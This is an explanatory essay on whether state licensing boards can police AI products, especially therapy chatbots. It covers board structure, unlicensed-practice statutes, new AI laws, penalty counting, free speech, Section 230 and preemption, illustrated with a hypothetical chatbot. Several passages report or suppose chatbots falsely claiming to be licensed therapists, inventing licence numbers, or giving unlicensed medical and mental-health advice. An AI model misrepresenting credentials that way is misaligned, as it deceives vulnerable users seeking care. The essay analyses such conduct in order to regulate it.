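# Can professional licensing boards police AI products?

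## What licensing boards do and how AI products reach them

A professional licensing board is a state body that decides who may work in a profession and disciplines those who do the work badly or dishonestly. About one American worker in five needs a government licence, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn’t Work*, a summary of a book by the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth. Licensed workers include barbers, alarm installers, nurses, dentists and doctors. Each board operates under a practice act, a statute that defines the profession's work and forbids anyone without a licence to do it. Doing or offering that work without a licence is called unlicensed practice or, for legal work, usually the unauthorized practice of law (UPL). Many states also have title protection, which forbids people to call themselves a "doctor" or "psychologist" without the matching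 licence.

Since 2025, states have applied these licensing rules to AI products that diagnose, counsel or give legal advice. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Rohit Chopra, who heads California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, has said that licensing rules still apply when companies use AI, and the agency is considering court action against violators, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026).

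The company a board acts against is usually an AI vendor, which builds or offers the product and holds no professional licence. Boards spend most of their effort on individual practitioners, and it is an open question whether they can regulate such companies. Their enforcement might be sporadic, and it might mainly protect the people and firms already licensed to do the work, who lose business if others are allowed to do it.

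### Boards and the bodies around them

Pennsylvania has 29 licensing boards and commissions, from accountancy to veterinary medicine. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *History of the Bureau* says each has between seven and seventeen members, drawn from both the profession and the general public. The governor appoints them and the state Senate confirms them. Governors elsewhere often have less choice. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most licensing, counts 23 states where a trade association in effect nominates the members of at least one board. Practitioners hold most seats on most boards, and fees from applicants and licence holders commonly fund the boards' work.

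Many boards have no investigators or lawyers and rely on those of a parent agency, a state department that houses several boards, such as Pennsylvania's Department of State or Illinois's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR). The National Governors Association's *State Governing Models for Occupational Regulation* (2022) describes a range from boards that hire their own staff and make every decision to boards that only advise a state official. CLEAR's *Professional and Occupational Regulation* (2020), a survey by an association of licensing regulators, drew 161 responses from 45 states and the District of Columbia. In the most common arrangement, with 25 mentions, the board made decisions and the agency handled the budget, staff and investigations. Fully independent boards had 20 mentions and purely advisory ones had nine. The decision to pursue a therapy chatbot may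 therefore rest with a group of psychologists or a civil servant, depending on the state.

A state's attorney general, its chief lawyer, enforces consumer protection law against any kind of business and in some states also prosecutes cases for the licensing boards. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that attorneys general now police AI products with consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws. In *File a Complaint Against a PA-Licensed Professional*, the Pennsylvania Department of State invites reports about any business that practises without a required licence, but sends complaints about businesses that no board licenses to the attorney general. A therapy chatbot could fit either description, so someone with a complaint about one may not know where to send it.

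Law is structured differently because the courts govern it. In Florida, the state supreme court has the power to prohibit unlicensed legal work. Under The Florida Bar's *Rules Governing the Investigation and Prosecution of the Unlicensed Practice of Law* (2026), the Bar, to which the state's lawyers belong, investigates and prosecutes such work as the court's "official arm". The court appoints a standing committee of 25 people, 12 of them nonlawyers, to decide which cases warrant a lawsuit.

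### Discipline and unlicensed practice

Boards do two jobs that people often confuse. One is to discipline licence holders. Boards have strong power here because they control the licence a practitioner needs to work, and a doctor who ignores a board's letters can lose it. FSMB's *About Physician Discipline*, from the national federation of state medical boards, lists the sanctions: reprimands, fines, compulsory training, probation, limits on what a doctor may do, suspension and revocation.

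The other job is to stop people from practising without a licence. In these cases there is no licence to revoke, and in some states the job doesn't belong to the board. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Jurisdiction* rule for health professions, the board has authority over licence holders and applicants, while the department handles everyone else. The division is less clear in Tennessee, where the Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Unlicensed Activity* describes a board that has jurisdiction only over licensed individuals but may still investigate unlicensed ones, fine them and order them to stop.

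Florida Statutes' *Unlicensed practice of a health care profession* gives the state's health department an unusually full set of tools. With probable cause, the department may send a cease-and-desist notice, a written demand to stop conduct it considers illegal. The recipient cannot demand a hearing over the notice, but the department must go to court for an injunction to enforce it. The department may also impose a penalty of $500 to $5,000 per incident, and each further day of practice after the notice counts as a separate violation. Practising without a licence is also a felony. Licensed professionals fund this enforcement through a $5 charge on every licence and renewal.

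At $5,000 a day, penalties for a year of defiance would total about $1.8 million. That would ruin someone giving illegal injections, but a large AI company could absorb it. The total would be far larger if the department treated every conversation as an incident, a term the section does not define. The department's methods were also developed for investigating people and physical premises. Florida's investigators go undercover, watch buildings and search business records, and they rely on local police for arrests, according to the Florida Department of Health's *New Board Member Handbook* (2024). In the fiscal year 2023–24, the department received 1,489 complaints about unlicensed activity and issued 505 cease-and-desist orders.

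### How a case proceeds

Most cases start with a complaint. The Medical Board of California's *Enforcement* page lists the usual sources as the public, other professionals, government bodies, anonymous informants, and people or institutions legally required to report. An analyst checks whether the complaint is within the board's jurisdiction and whether it is urgent. If it concerns the quality of care, a medical consultant reviews the records. In Pennsylvania, a paralegal does the initial review. In Wisconsin, panels of board members screen complaints with agency staff, according to the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services' *Case Handling Process*.

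Investigators then interview witnesses and collect documents, which in Pennsylvania takes from a few days to several months. If the question is one of professional judgement, experts then review the case. The Medical Board of California (2025) has about 860 experts, who assess whether a doctor departed from the accepted standard of care, and how far. A single act of simple negligence is not enough for formal action. The board also needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil suit but lower than in a criminal trial.

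At this point the staff can close the file, send a warning or bring charges. Under the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Process for Professional Licensing Complaints*, a prosecutor brings charges by filing an order to show cause, and the licence holder has 30 days to answer. If the case doesn't settle, a hearing examiner takes evidence and proposes a decision, which the board adopts or rewrites. The licence holder may then appeal to the Commonwealth Court. California's procedure is similar, except that a deputy attorney general drafts the charges and an administrative law judge hears them. A panel of the board may increase the judge's proposed penalty only after its members have read the whole record.

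A case against someone without a licence begins in much the same way, but the standard of care hardly matters. Investigators need to show that the person did work reserved for licence holders or claimed the right to do it. A letter or citation may settle the matter. If it does not, the state asks a court for an order. Pennsylvania's medical practice act lets a court grant one without proof of injury. The state's medical board relied on that provision in its May 2026 suit against the company behind Character.AI (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity*, 2026).

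Florida's procedure for legal work has more steps. The complainant signs under penalty of perjury, a lawyer for the bar reviews the complaint, and a local committee investigates, using subpoenas from a court clerk if necessary. The local committee can accept a cease-and-desist affidavit, and the standing committee may add a penalty of up to $500 per incident. Before the bar can sue, the standing committee must approve the lawsuit and a member of the bar's board of governors must review it. The bar then petitions the state supreme court, which may send factual disputes to a referee, who is a serving or retired judge. The referee can recommend restitution and a penalty of up to $1,000 per incident, but the court makes the final decision. Because these penalties are small, a company would be more concerned about an injunction.

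### Three ways an AI product meets the system

Tarnwell is a hypothetical therapy chatbot that an unlicensed company offers in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's 2025 *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is a convenient law to test it against because it covers both professionals who use AI and companies that offer therapy to the public.

Suppose first that a psychologist buys Tarnwell to write up session notes. The act allows this if she keeps full responsibility for the output. If the tool works from a recorded or transcribed session, she must also tell the client in writing what it is for and obtain consent. Clicking to accept general terms of use does not count as consent. If she lets Tarnwell hold therapeutic conversations with her clients or detect their emotions, she breaks the law and could lose her licence. The rule affects the vendor only indirectly, by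 making customers careful about what they buy.

Suppose that Tarnwell's page in an app store promises "your own licensed therapist", or that the model invents a licence number when a user asks for one. Illinois forbids any company to advertise therapy unless a licensed individual conducts it. In Florida, presenting oneself as able to practise a health profession counts as an attempt to practise it, whatever the means of communication. Such claims are comparatively easy to prove, because an investigator needs a screenshot and the state's licence register. The state can also act before a patient is harmed, an advantage that the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* (2026) stresses. But the essay predicts that blatant cases will become rare, because companies have strong reasons to eliminate such claims.

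Tarnwell's maker deletes the word "therapist", calls the product a wellness companion and adds a disclaimer. The chatbot still asks users about their sleep and mood, raises the possibility of depression and takes them through exercises, with no professional involved. The Illinois definition of therapy covers services that diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health, which seems to include Tarnwell. But the act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and the company would certainly argue that it sells those. The act's longest list of forbidden behaviour, which includes empathy and reassurance in response to distress, is of limited help to the state because it defines the "therapeutic communication" that licensed professionals may not hand over to AI, and the ban on companies does not use that term.

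It is hard to tell when a chat becomes mental health treatment, and the wording of one statute is only part of the reason. As the Petrie-Flom Center essay notes, conversation is the treatment in mental health care, so a chat can move from companionship to assessment to care without any visible step. With a human therapist, an outsider can look for an appointment, a fee or a consulting room. A chatbot is always available, usually for a flat subscription, and people use the same window for homework. General-purpose assistants raise the issue too. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* (2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT violated California law when it advised a man on treatment for his mental health.

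If IDFPR found a violation, it could impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, and the order would have the force of a court judgment. A state may also want products like Tarnwell on the market. Utah offers AI companies regulatory mitigation agreements, contracts that temporarily relax specified rules in return for safeguards and reporting. A regulator can also publish a non-prosecution policy, a statement that it will ordinarily not pursue certain conduct if stated conditions are met.

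### Four tests of effective policing

A board can write to Tarnwell's maker and announce that it has done so without changing anything. Four tests distinguish effective policing from this kind of activity.

1. The state needs legal power over the vendor. The practice act has to cover a company and its software as well as a human impostor, and someone must be able to bring that company, which may be based in another state, before a tribunal whose orders bind it.

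2. It must be able to find violations and prove them. A system that waits for complaints works tolerably when a patient knows that a surgeon has hurt them. Tarnwell's users talk to it alone, may never suspect that it did reserved work, and may get a different answer if they ask again after an update.

3. The product's behaviour has to change. If Tarnwell loses the word "therapist" and keeps the same conversations, the state has improved the label, and a suicidal user gets the same replies as before. Counts of letters and fines cannot show whether this has happened.

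4. The state should choose its targets by harm and not by competition. Board members often practise the profession that a chatbot threatens to undercut, which creates a risk of regulatory capture: a regulator serving the interests of a group it regulates instead of the public's. The US Supreme Court addressed the problem in 2015, in a case about dentists who had tried to drive out cheap teeth-whitening shops. A board under practitioners' control has immunity from federal antitrust law only with active supervision, meaning review by state officials who can veto its decisions. Motive is hard to observe directly. It helps to know whether users or rival practitioners made the complaint, and whether the board pursued a dangerous product or merely a cheap one.

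## What statutes and court rulings allow a board to do to an AI company

A medical board can go quite far against an AI company without any new law, because boards had power over unlicensed practitioners long before chatbots existed. In Pennsylvania, whose medical practice act dates from 1985, the statute *Unauthorized practice of medicine and surgery* bars anyone but a medical doctor from practising medicine, purporting to practise it, using a doctor's title, or otherwise claiming authority to practise. Under *Injunctions against unlawful practice* (1985), the medical board or the state's licensing commissioner may petition for an injunction without proving injury. If the court finds unlawful practice, it must order the defendant to stop.

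This suits chatbots well because a user who got bad advice about medication may never connect it with what happened later. A board that had to prove the connection would need medical records and an expert witness, but under the Pennsylvania act a transcript may be enough. However, an injunction governs only future conduct and compensates nobody.

### Whether a company can practise medicine

The act restricts what a "person" may do. Pennsylvania's general rules for reading statutes define "person" to include corporations and limited liability companies, unless the context clearly indicates otherwise, and reserve "individual" for human beings. That definition covers an AI vendor, but a defence lawyer could point to two passages as contrary context. The injunction lasts until "he" obtains a licence, which a company cannot do. Pennsylvania Statutes' *Penalties* (1985) applies to "any person,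 or the responsible officer or employee of any corporation", which could imply that a corporation is not a person. The legislature more likely added that phrase to reach managers as well as their firms. A first offence is a misdemeanour punishable by a fine of up to $2,000, up to six months in prison, or both. For a large company, the possibility of charges against an executive would matter more than the fine.

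Because software is not a person under these definitions, a board must sue the company and argue that it practises medicine through the chatbot. The Petrie-Flom Center essay describes Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies this way. The argument is easiest to make when the product claims to hold a licence, because the company can break the law by purporting to practise, even if the software did nothing a doctor would recognise as medicine. The law firm Cooley concludes that the bar for proving unauthorised practice "appears low".

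The board's case is less certain if the chatbot gives advice without claiming any credentials. The act defines medicine as the art and science that aims at curing disease and preserving health. Read literally, that would cover a newspaper's health column, so a court would have to narrow it, and the act does not specify whether a chatbot would still be covered. The company would compare its product to a book. The board would answer that a book does not ask the reader about symptoms and then suggest a diagnosis.

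Pennsylvania can also fine unlicensed practitioners. The 1985 act allowed the board to fine them up to $1,000, and a newer law covering all the state's boards allows $10,000 per violation. One provision of the newer law penalises companies that help an individual practise without a licence. It would cover a clinic that hires a fake doctor but not a company that runs a chatbot, since no individual is practising. The board would have to charge the company itself with practising without a licence.

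California officials disagreed about whether existing law was enough to stop AI systems from posing as doctors. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) reports that the board's staff believed the state's practice act already prohibited this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) identified a gap in existing law, which explicitly applied only when individuals or corporations were misrepresented as medical providers. A company could therefore argue that the law did not cover a product that called itself a doctor, and California passed legislation to rule out that argument.

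### Statutes written for AI

Four laws from 2025 show how differently states have approached the problem. Only California's gives the main enforcement role to the licensing boards.

| Law | What a vendor may not do | Enforcer | Penalty | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act | Provide, advertise or offer therapy unless a licensed individual conducts it | IDFPR, the parent agency | Up to $10,000 per violation, after a hearing | Self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy; peer support; religious counselling |
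| Nevada AB 406 | Claim that an AI system can provide mental health care, or offer one "specifically programmed" to do so | A division of the state health department | Up to $15,000 per violation, through a lawsuit | Self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care; administrative tools for professionals |
| California AB 489 | Use titles or phrases that falsely imply a health care licence or a licensed human | The board for the profession concerned | Injunctions and existing penalties; no new amount | None listed, but the law covers only claims |
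| Utah HB 452 | Hide that a mental health chatbot is AI, sell users' health information, or run undisclosed advertisements in chats | Division of Consumer Protection | Up to $2,500 per violation, and up to $5,000 for violating an order | Scripted exercises; tools that only connect users with a therapist |

Illinois comes closest to reserving therapy for humans. Tarnwell's maker would have to rely on the self-help exemption, because the other two cover peer support, which the Illinois General Assembly defined as the work of individuals with "lived experience", and religious counselling, which it defined as the work of clergy. The maker also could not argue that its product is not AI. The National Law Review's *Illinois Becomes the First State to Regulate the Use of AI Mental* (2025) sets out the state's definition, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate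 outputs. The ban on unlicensed therapy doesn't depend on that definition anyway, since it applies to services provided by any means.

The Illinois act lets IDFPR fine a company but contains no injunction clause. Unless the department can rely on another statute, a company willing to pay the fines could continue as before. The act was meant to protect both patients and the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers, and IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) lists both among its benefits. The department, lawmakers and the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers worked on the act together.

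The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids a company to offer a system specifically programmed to provide a service that would count as professional mental health care "if provided by a natural person". A court therefore need not decide whether software can practise, only whether a human providing the same service would be practising. But the words "specifically programmed" probably exclude a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, even if many people use it for therapy. The bill's ban on claims is broader, because it covers implicit as well as explicit statements and applies to any AI system. A company whose model generates a false credential might argue that it did not "knowingly cause or program" the statement, though that defence would weaken once someone had reported the problem.

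Nevada's licensing boards have a smaller role. If a psychologist lets an AI system treat a patient directly, the psychologist's board may discipline them for unprofessional conduct. The health department deals with the vendor. It must sue to collect a penalty and pay the money into the state's general fund. Like the Illinois act, the section on vendors does not provide for an injunction.

Stopping the conduct is easier in California. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) makes the existing rules on professional titles enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those titles in its advertising or "functionality". "Functionality" covers what the chatbot writes in a conversation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), says the bill is meant to subject AI developers and deployers to the same oversight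 as others who misuse titles. A board may seek an injunction only with the approval of the director of the Department of Consumer Affairs, so the practitioners on the board cannot seek one on their own.

AB 489 does not forbid an AI system to give medical or psychological advice. The law adds nothing to the older practice acts if Tarnwell discloses that it is software, uses no professional title and then conducts something very like therapy. The boards' plans are also modest. The Medical Board of California expected to create a code for tracking complaints and publish an article in its newsletter. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* mentions reviews of chatbots and websites, cease-and-desist letters, citations and formal discipline. However, most of the advisory concerns psychologists and trainees who use AI in their work, and formal discipline is useful only against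 licence holders.

Utah regulates mental health chatbots but does not ban them. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) defines a mental health chatbot partly by what a reasonable person would believe it can do, so the rules would still apply to Tarnwell if the word "therapist" were deleted. The chatbot would have to disclose that it is AI before a user first gets access, again when a user returns after a week's absence, and whenever a user asks. A court may issue an injunction, order the company to give up money it made through violations, and direct that money to injured consumers. If the state wins, the company pays the state's legal and investigative costs, which reduces the financial risk for a small agency bringing a case against a well-funded defendant.

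A separate provision, Utah Code's *Mental health chatbots*, gives a supplier a defence if the state accuses it of unlicensed practice. The supplier must have written a safety policy, filed it with the licensing division and complied with it at the time of the alleged violation. Among other things, the policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in development and how tests ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than a human therapist would. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing began accepting these filings on 7 May 2025, according to its *Mental Health Chatbot* page. Suppliers must file the policy but don't need approval for it, so the division may not examine it closely until something has gone wrong. The defence suggests that Utah's legislators thought unlicensed-practice cases against companies could succeed.

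### How many states have banned AI therapy

Lists of the bans differ. Ruder counted seven states in November 2026. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a list on a wellness app's website, counted six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots. Moen's list omits Colorado and Maine, which Ruder includes, and adds Utah, whose law is not a ban. The Petrie-Flom Center essay describes Tennessee's law as a restriction on mental health titles, even narrower than California's. If that is right, Tennessee has banned only one way of selling therapy chatbots. The word "ban" in such counts covers both laws that would take Tarnwell off the market and laws that would make it change its label.

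The label rules are spreading faster. Delaware has forbidden any "nonhuman entity" to use titles such as "doctor" and "registered nurse", and according to Cooley the law also bars one from practising medicine or holding a licence. Twelve states have laws on companion chatbots, products designed for continuing personal conversation. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies bans on misrepresenting licensed professional services as a common theme, along with disclosure, crisis protocols and protection of minors. Nine of the twelve take effect only in 2027.

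Proposals in California and New York go further. Ibarra (2026) reported in September, in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice, California Lawmakers Try to Set Some*, that Senator Steve Padilla's bill in California would allow AI to support clinicians but not to practise psychotherapy. California was not among Ruder's seven states two months later. New York's Senate Bill 7263 would make a chatbot's owner liable for damages if the chatbot gives substantive advice that would be unlicensed practice if a human gave it. The bill covers law as well as the health professions, and owners would be liable even if they told users that they were talking to a machine. A Senate committee approved the bill in early 2026, but Moen's October list of enacted therapy-chatbot laws does not include New York. Injured users would enforce the bill through lawsuits, so enforcement would not depend on the boards.

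State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Whether such a law affects a company depends on the law's definitions and exemptions. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology firms are pushing for wording that would leave some of their main products outside the new safety rules. The phrase "specifically programmed" in Nevada's law shows how a few words can determine which products a law covers.

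### What counts as one violation

The maximum fine in a statute means little until someone decides how many times it applies. The Next Web reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, or roughly $1,260 per second. A single Illinois fine of $10,000 would equal about eight seconds of that revenue, Nevada's maximum about 12 seconds, and Utah's about two.

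Suppose that IDFPR found 10,000 unlawful conversations and treated each one as a violation. The maximum penalty would be $100 million, which is only about 22 hours of revenue but enough to make a company change a product. If IDFPR instead counted each day the product was available, the maximum for a full year would be $3.65 million, or about 48 minutes of revenue. The maximum for the same conduct could be $10,000, $3.65 million or $100 million, depending on how IDFPR counts violations.

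The Illinois, Nevada and Utah laws do not define what counts as one violation, though the Illinois act tells the department to consider the degree of harm and the circumstances. An Oklahoma law on health care providers, however, makes each day a separate offence, with a penalty of $500 to $5,000 for people who are not licensed providers. California's AB 489 counts each use of a prohibited term, so a chatbot that calls itself a doctor five times in one conversation would produce five violations. AB 489 sets no penalty amount of its own, so the total depends on whatever penalty the older title rules provide.

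Counting violations by the day suits a person with an office, but it treats a chatbot with a million users the same as one with ten. Counting by the conversation reflects the scale of the product, but it can produce absurd totals for a small firm. If 2,000 people in Illinois used Tarnwell once a week for a year, its maker would face a maximum fine of about $1 billion. No department would seriously ask for that, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines, which the Supreme Court has interpreted as fines grossly disproportionate to the offence. IDFPR would also have to prove that the conversations took place, and the records are on the company's servers. The threat of a large count is probably most useful in negotiation, because a company cannot be sure that a court would reject it.

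### Free speech and false credentials

Chatbots produce words, and the First Amendment limits how states may regulate speech. Courts review some speech laws under strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail this test. They review others under intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. In 2018 the Supreme Court declined to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection, but it left states free to regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech.

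Rules on professional titles are the safest for a state to enforce. The Constitution does not protect false or misleading commercial claims, such as "your own licensed therapist" in an advertisement for Tarnwell. The case is less clear for a fictional psychiatrist in a role-playing app, because the company would argue that users know the character is fictional, just as viewers know that an actor playing a doctor is not one. The state's best evidence would be a transcript in which a user sincerely asked whether the chatbot was licensed and it gave a licence number.

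Bans on advice are harder to defend, and the Supreme Court made them harder still in March 2026. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who uses only conversation in her work, challenged a Colorado law that forbids attempts to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The court held, by eight votes to one, that the law regulated speech based on viewpoint as Colorado applied it to her talk therapy. It sent the case back to the lower courts for more rigorous review.

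Tarnwell's maker would cite *Chiles* to show that therapy conducted entirely in words is speech, even though states license the people who do it. After this ruling, a state can't defeat that objection by calling the conversation a treatment. But two differences between the cases help the state. Colorado's law allowed counsellors to support one outcome and forbade them to pursue another, while the Illinois ban applies whatever Tarnwell advises. Chiles also held a licence and did not dispute that Colorado could require one. Justice Elena Kagan, who agreed with the majority, wrote separately that a law restricting therapy without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question, and a therapy-chatbot ban looks like that kind of law.

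Earlier federal appeals court rulings were more favourable to licensing. *360 Virtual Drone Services v. Ritter* (2024) concerned Michael Jones, a drone photographer in North Carolina who wanted to sell aerial maps with measurements. The state's board for engineers and surveyors told Jones that this was surveying without a licence, despite a disclaimer on his website. The Fourth Circuit treated the licensing rule as a regulation of professional conduct, applied a relaxed form of intermediate scrutiny and upheld it, partly because the rule governed a whole profession and inaccurate maps could have economic and legal consequences for customers. The same reasoning would count against Tarnwell, which gives paying customers personal advice in private about their health. That reasoning is less certain since *Chiles*, because the Supreme Court was unwilling to let a state turn speech into conduct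 by calling it professional work. Jones's maps also had a use apart from conversation, which is all a therapy chatbot offers.

In *Upsolve v. James*, a nonprofit wanted to train volunteers who are not lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers facing debt-collection suits. The training covered only how to complete a standard form to answer the suit. A trial judge blocked the state from prosecuting the volunteers. In September 2025 the Second Circuit gave the state a partial win by overturning that decision. It agreed that New York's rules on unlicensed legal practice regulated speech when applied to the volunteers, but it held that the rules were content-neutral and sent the case back for intermediate scrutiny.

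Under *Upsolve*, evidence matters for a company that offers a legal chatbot, because intermediate scrutiny requires some fit between the restriction and the harm. A judge would have reason to doubt a complete ban on a chatbot that accurately completes one form for people who would otherwise have no help, but not on an untested chatbot that advises on any legal problem. The state might also have to explain why a warning or a testing requirement would not protect the public well enough. An outright ban on Tarnwell would raise the same question, since Utah law starts with disclosure and safety policies.

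The Third Circuit reasoned differently in August 2026, when it upheld New Jersey's rule that doctors from other states need a New Jersey licence to consult patients there by video. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that the court found the requirement fits a centuries-old tradition of regulating medical practice and does not trigger strict scrutiny. This ruling is probably the most useful one for a medical board, because it came after *Chiles* and concerns consultations that consist largely of talk. A chatbot that diagnoses chest pain and suggests a prescription falls well within that tradition. Counselling has been regulated for much less time, as Connecticut passed the first state law on licensing psychologists in 1945. A psychology board that relied on history would have to persuade a court to treat talk therapy as a branch of medicine.

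All four disputes concerned human speakers, and courts have not agreed that a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that stage that it was, in a suit over the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI. Even if the software has no rights, its maker can assert its own right to publish and its users' right to receive information. A state that wants to avoid the issue has a strong reason to start with cases about false credentials.

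### Section 230 and who wrote the words

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of information someone else provided. It overrides inconsistent state laws, and it has no exception for professional licensing. If a human user posts bad medical advice on a forum, a state board can pursue the user but generally not the forum.

A company loses this protection for information it is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing. Tarnwell's users type questions, but the company's own model generates new text in reply, including the suggestions about depression. Under the ordinary meaning of the statute, Tarnwell's maker is a creator of that text and has no immunity for it. The company could argue that the model only rearranges what other people wrote in its training data, but a human author could make a similar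 argument about a book.

User-made characters complicate this. On Character.AI, a user may choose a character's name and write the description that calls it a psychiatrist. The platform can fairly argue that another person provided the description, but that argument is much weaker for a licence number its model makes up during a chat. A board that wants to avoid a fight over Section 230 should therefore base its case on the conversation rather than the profile page. An app store that merely lists Tarnwell is closer to the forum, so boards will have trouble using Apple or Google to reach a small vendor that ignores them.

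### Companies in other states

Most AI companies have no office in the state whose board objects to them, so the new laws apply based on the user's location. Illinois's law covers services offered to the public in Illinois, and Nevada's covers systems available to a person in Nevada. Utah's protects anyone who is in the state while using the chatbot. Medical boards have long applied the same principle to telehealth, and the New Jersey ruling supports it.

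A court also needs jurisdiction over the company. Under the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court*, a business that deliberately serves a state's market can be sued there over matters connected with that market. A subscription service with thousands of customers in Illinois will struggle to contest jurisdiction there, while a free product with few users in the state has a better argument. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit reduced that uncertainty for western states when it allowed a Californian to sue the Canadian company Shopify in California over data it had taken from his phone during an online purchase, ruling that the company did not have to single out California.

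An order against an AI company is easier to get than to enforce. An Illinois agency that wants documents from a company in California may need help from a California court. States normally enforce one another's civil judgments, but the Supreme Court has long recognised an exception for penalties. In 1888 it refused to help Wisconsin collect a penalty from an insurance company in Louisiana. IDFPR's orders count as judgments in Illinois, but a vendor with no money there could argue that its fine is a penalty that other states need not collect. A large company that wants to keep operating in Illinois will usually pay, but an anonymous developer abroad may not respond.

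### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could end much of this by law but has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. According to Cooley, the order told the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy, directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones, and asked for draft legislation to override them. The order did not itself cancel any state law, because a president cannot do that alone.

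The bills before Congress at the end of 2026 would leave states more room to regulate AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, which have not become law and would not override stronger state rules. Congress's approach to state rules could change quickly, as AI companies continue to ask for a single national standard.

An old practice act is less exposed to federal preemption than a new AI law. Illinois's therapy act and California's AB 489 name AI, so they are obvious candidates for a federal list of burdensome AI laws. Pennsylvania's medical practice act predates the technology by decades and applies to everyone without a licence. To exempt AI companies from it, Congress would have to pass a statute displacing ordinary medical licensing for software, a much larger step than overriding a chatbot law.

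Regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might also prevent states from banning some AI products. Software intended to diagnose or treat a disease can be a medical device under federal law, and Cooley argues that the agency already has enough authority to regulate chatbots that do this. General wellness products are exempt. Federal law bars states from adding their own safety requirements to some devices, and the protection is strongest for devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. If a therapy chatbot ever passed that review, its maker would have a serious argument that Illinois could not ban it. The argument would not help the maker of a wellness companion who avoids FDA regulation by claiming that the product doesn't treat anything.

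## Who controls the boards and what follows from it

On most boards, practitioners decide which AI companies to use the board's legal power against, and some of them stand to lose customers to those companies' products. Economists have two main theories of how practitioners use this power, one that licensing protects buyers and the other that it works as a cartel, an agreement among competitors to limit competition.

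### Two theories of licensing

The protection theory starts from the difficulty of judging a professional's work. Suppose half the therapists in a town offer sessions worth $200 to a client, half offer sessions worth $40, and clients cannot tell which is which. Clients will pay no more than the average, $120. If a good therapist needs $150 a session to stay in business, the good ones leave, and only the $40 sessions remain. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) traces this reasoning to a 1970 paper by George Akerlof and to Hayne Leland's 1979 model, in which licensing keeps out the worst sellers. It also cites a 1986 model by Carl Shapiro in which licensing benefits some consumers and only raises prices for others.

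In a Hoover Institution (2026) interview with Rebecca Haw Allensworth, the economist Steven Davis argued that certification often works as well as licensing when customers are poorly informed. Under certification, anyone may do the work, but sellers must tell customers whether they have met a standard. Allensworth agreed about court reporters, whose customers, courts and lawyers, have plenty of experience buying transcripts. She would keep licensing for medicine, partly because some patients, such as prisoners, have little choice of doctor. States face the same choice with therapy chatbots. Utah's disclosures and safety policies are closer to certification, while Illinois's ban is closer to licensing.

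The cartel theory owes much to George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Each practitioner gains a lot when the state keeps competitors out, while each customer loses too little to organise against it. In *Cartels by Another Name* (2014), Edlin and Haw (later Allensworth) apply antitrust thinking to licensing boards. Board members are competitors who meet to agree on limits to entry and, unlike a private cartel, they can often threaten outsiders with criminal penalties.

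Edlin and Haw say licensing raises wages by 18 percent and cite an estimate that it costs consumers $116 billion to $139 billion a year. The estimate uses licensed workers' higher wages to calculate how much money moves from customers to practitioners, so it leaves out any improvement in the service. Edlin and Haw concede that some licensing rules improve quality and safety enough to justify their cost.

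### What the theories predict about an AI vendor

Suppose Tarnwell costs $20 a month and a psychologist in the same town charges $150 a session. Under the protection theory, the psychology board should care about how badly Tarnwell can hurt people and whether they would notice the harm, regardless of the price. Under the cartel theory, the board should care about how many paying clients Tarnwell takes from psychologists. It would have little reason to pursue a chatbot used only by people who could never afford a psychologist, though those users may be the ones most in need of protection.

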